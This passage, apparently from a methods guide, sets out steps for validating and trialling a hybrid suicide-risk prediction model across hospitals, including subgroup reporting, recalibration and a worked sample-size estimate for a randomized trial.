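4. **Test it on an outside population.** Freeze the model, then apply it at other hospitals and in later years. Report results for separate groups too. Wilimitis and colleagues found that the records model did much better for White patients than for others.
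5. **Check calibration.** If the hybrid's predicted risks are too high or too low at a new hospital, the team can adjust them to local data, but should then test the model again on new patients.
6. **Run a trial of the decisions.** Randomly assign clinics to use the hybrid, the simple baseline or neither. Count attempts and deaths, and also harms such as unnecessary admissions and care denied to people without a flag.

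The trial would have to be large. Suppose 4.8% of the people flagged would attempt suicide, as in the worked example, and help would prevent a fifth of those attempts. A trial that randomly assigned flagged people to get help or usual care would need about 7,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To find them, the team would have to run the model on about 270,000 patients. Randomly assigning whole clinics would require more patients, and comparing the hybrid with the simple baseline would require even more, because the two would flag many of the same people. If the team also offered help at random to some people below the threshold, it could learn whether the people at highest risk benefit most.
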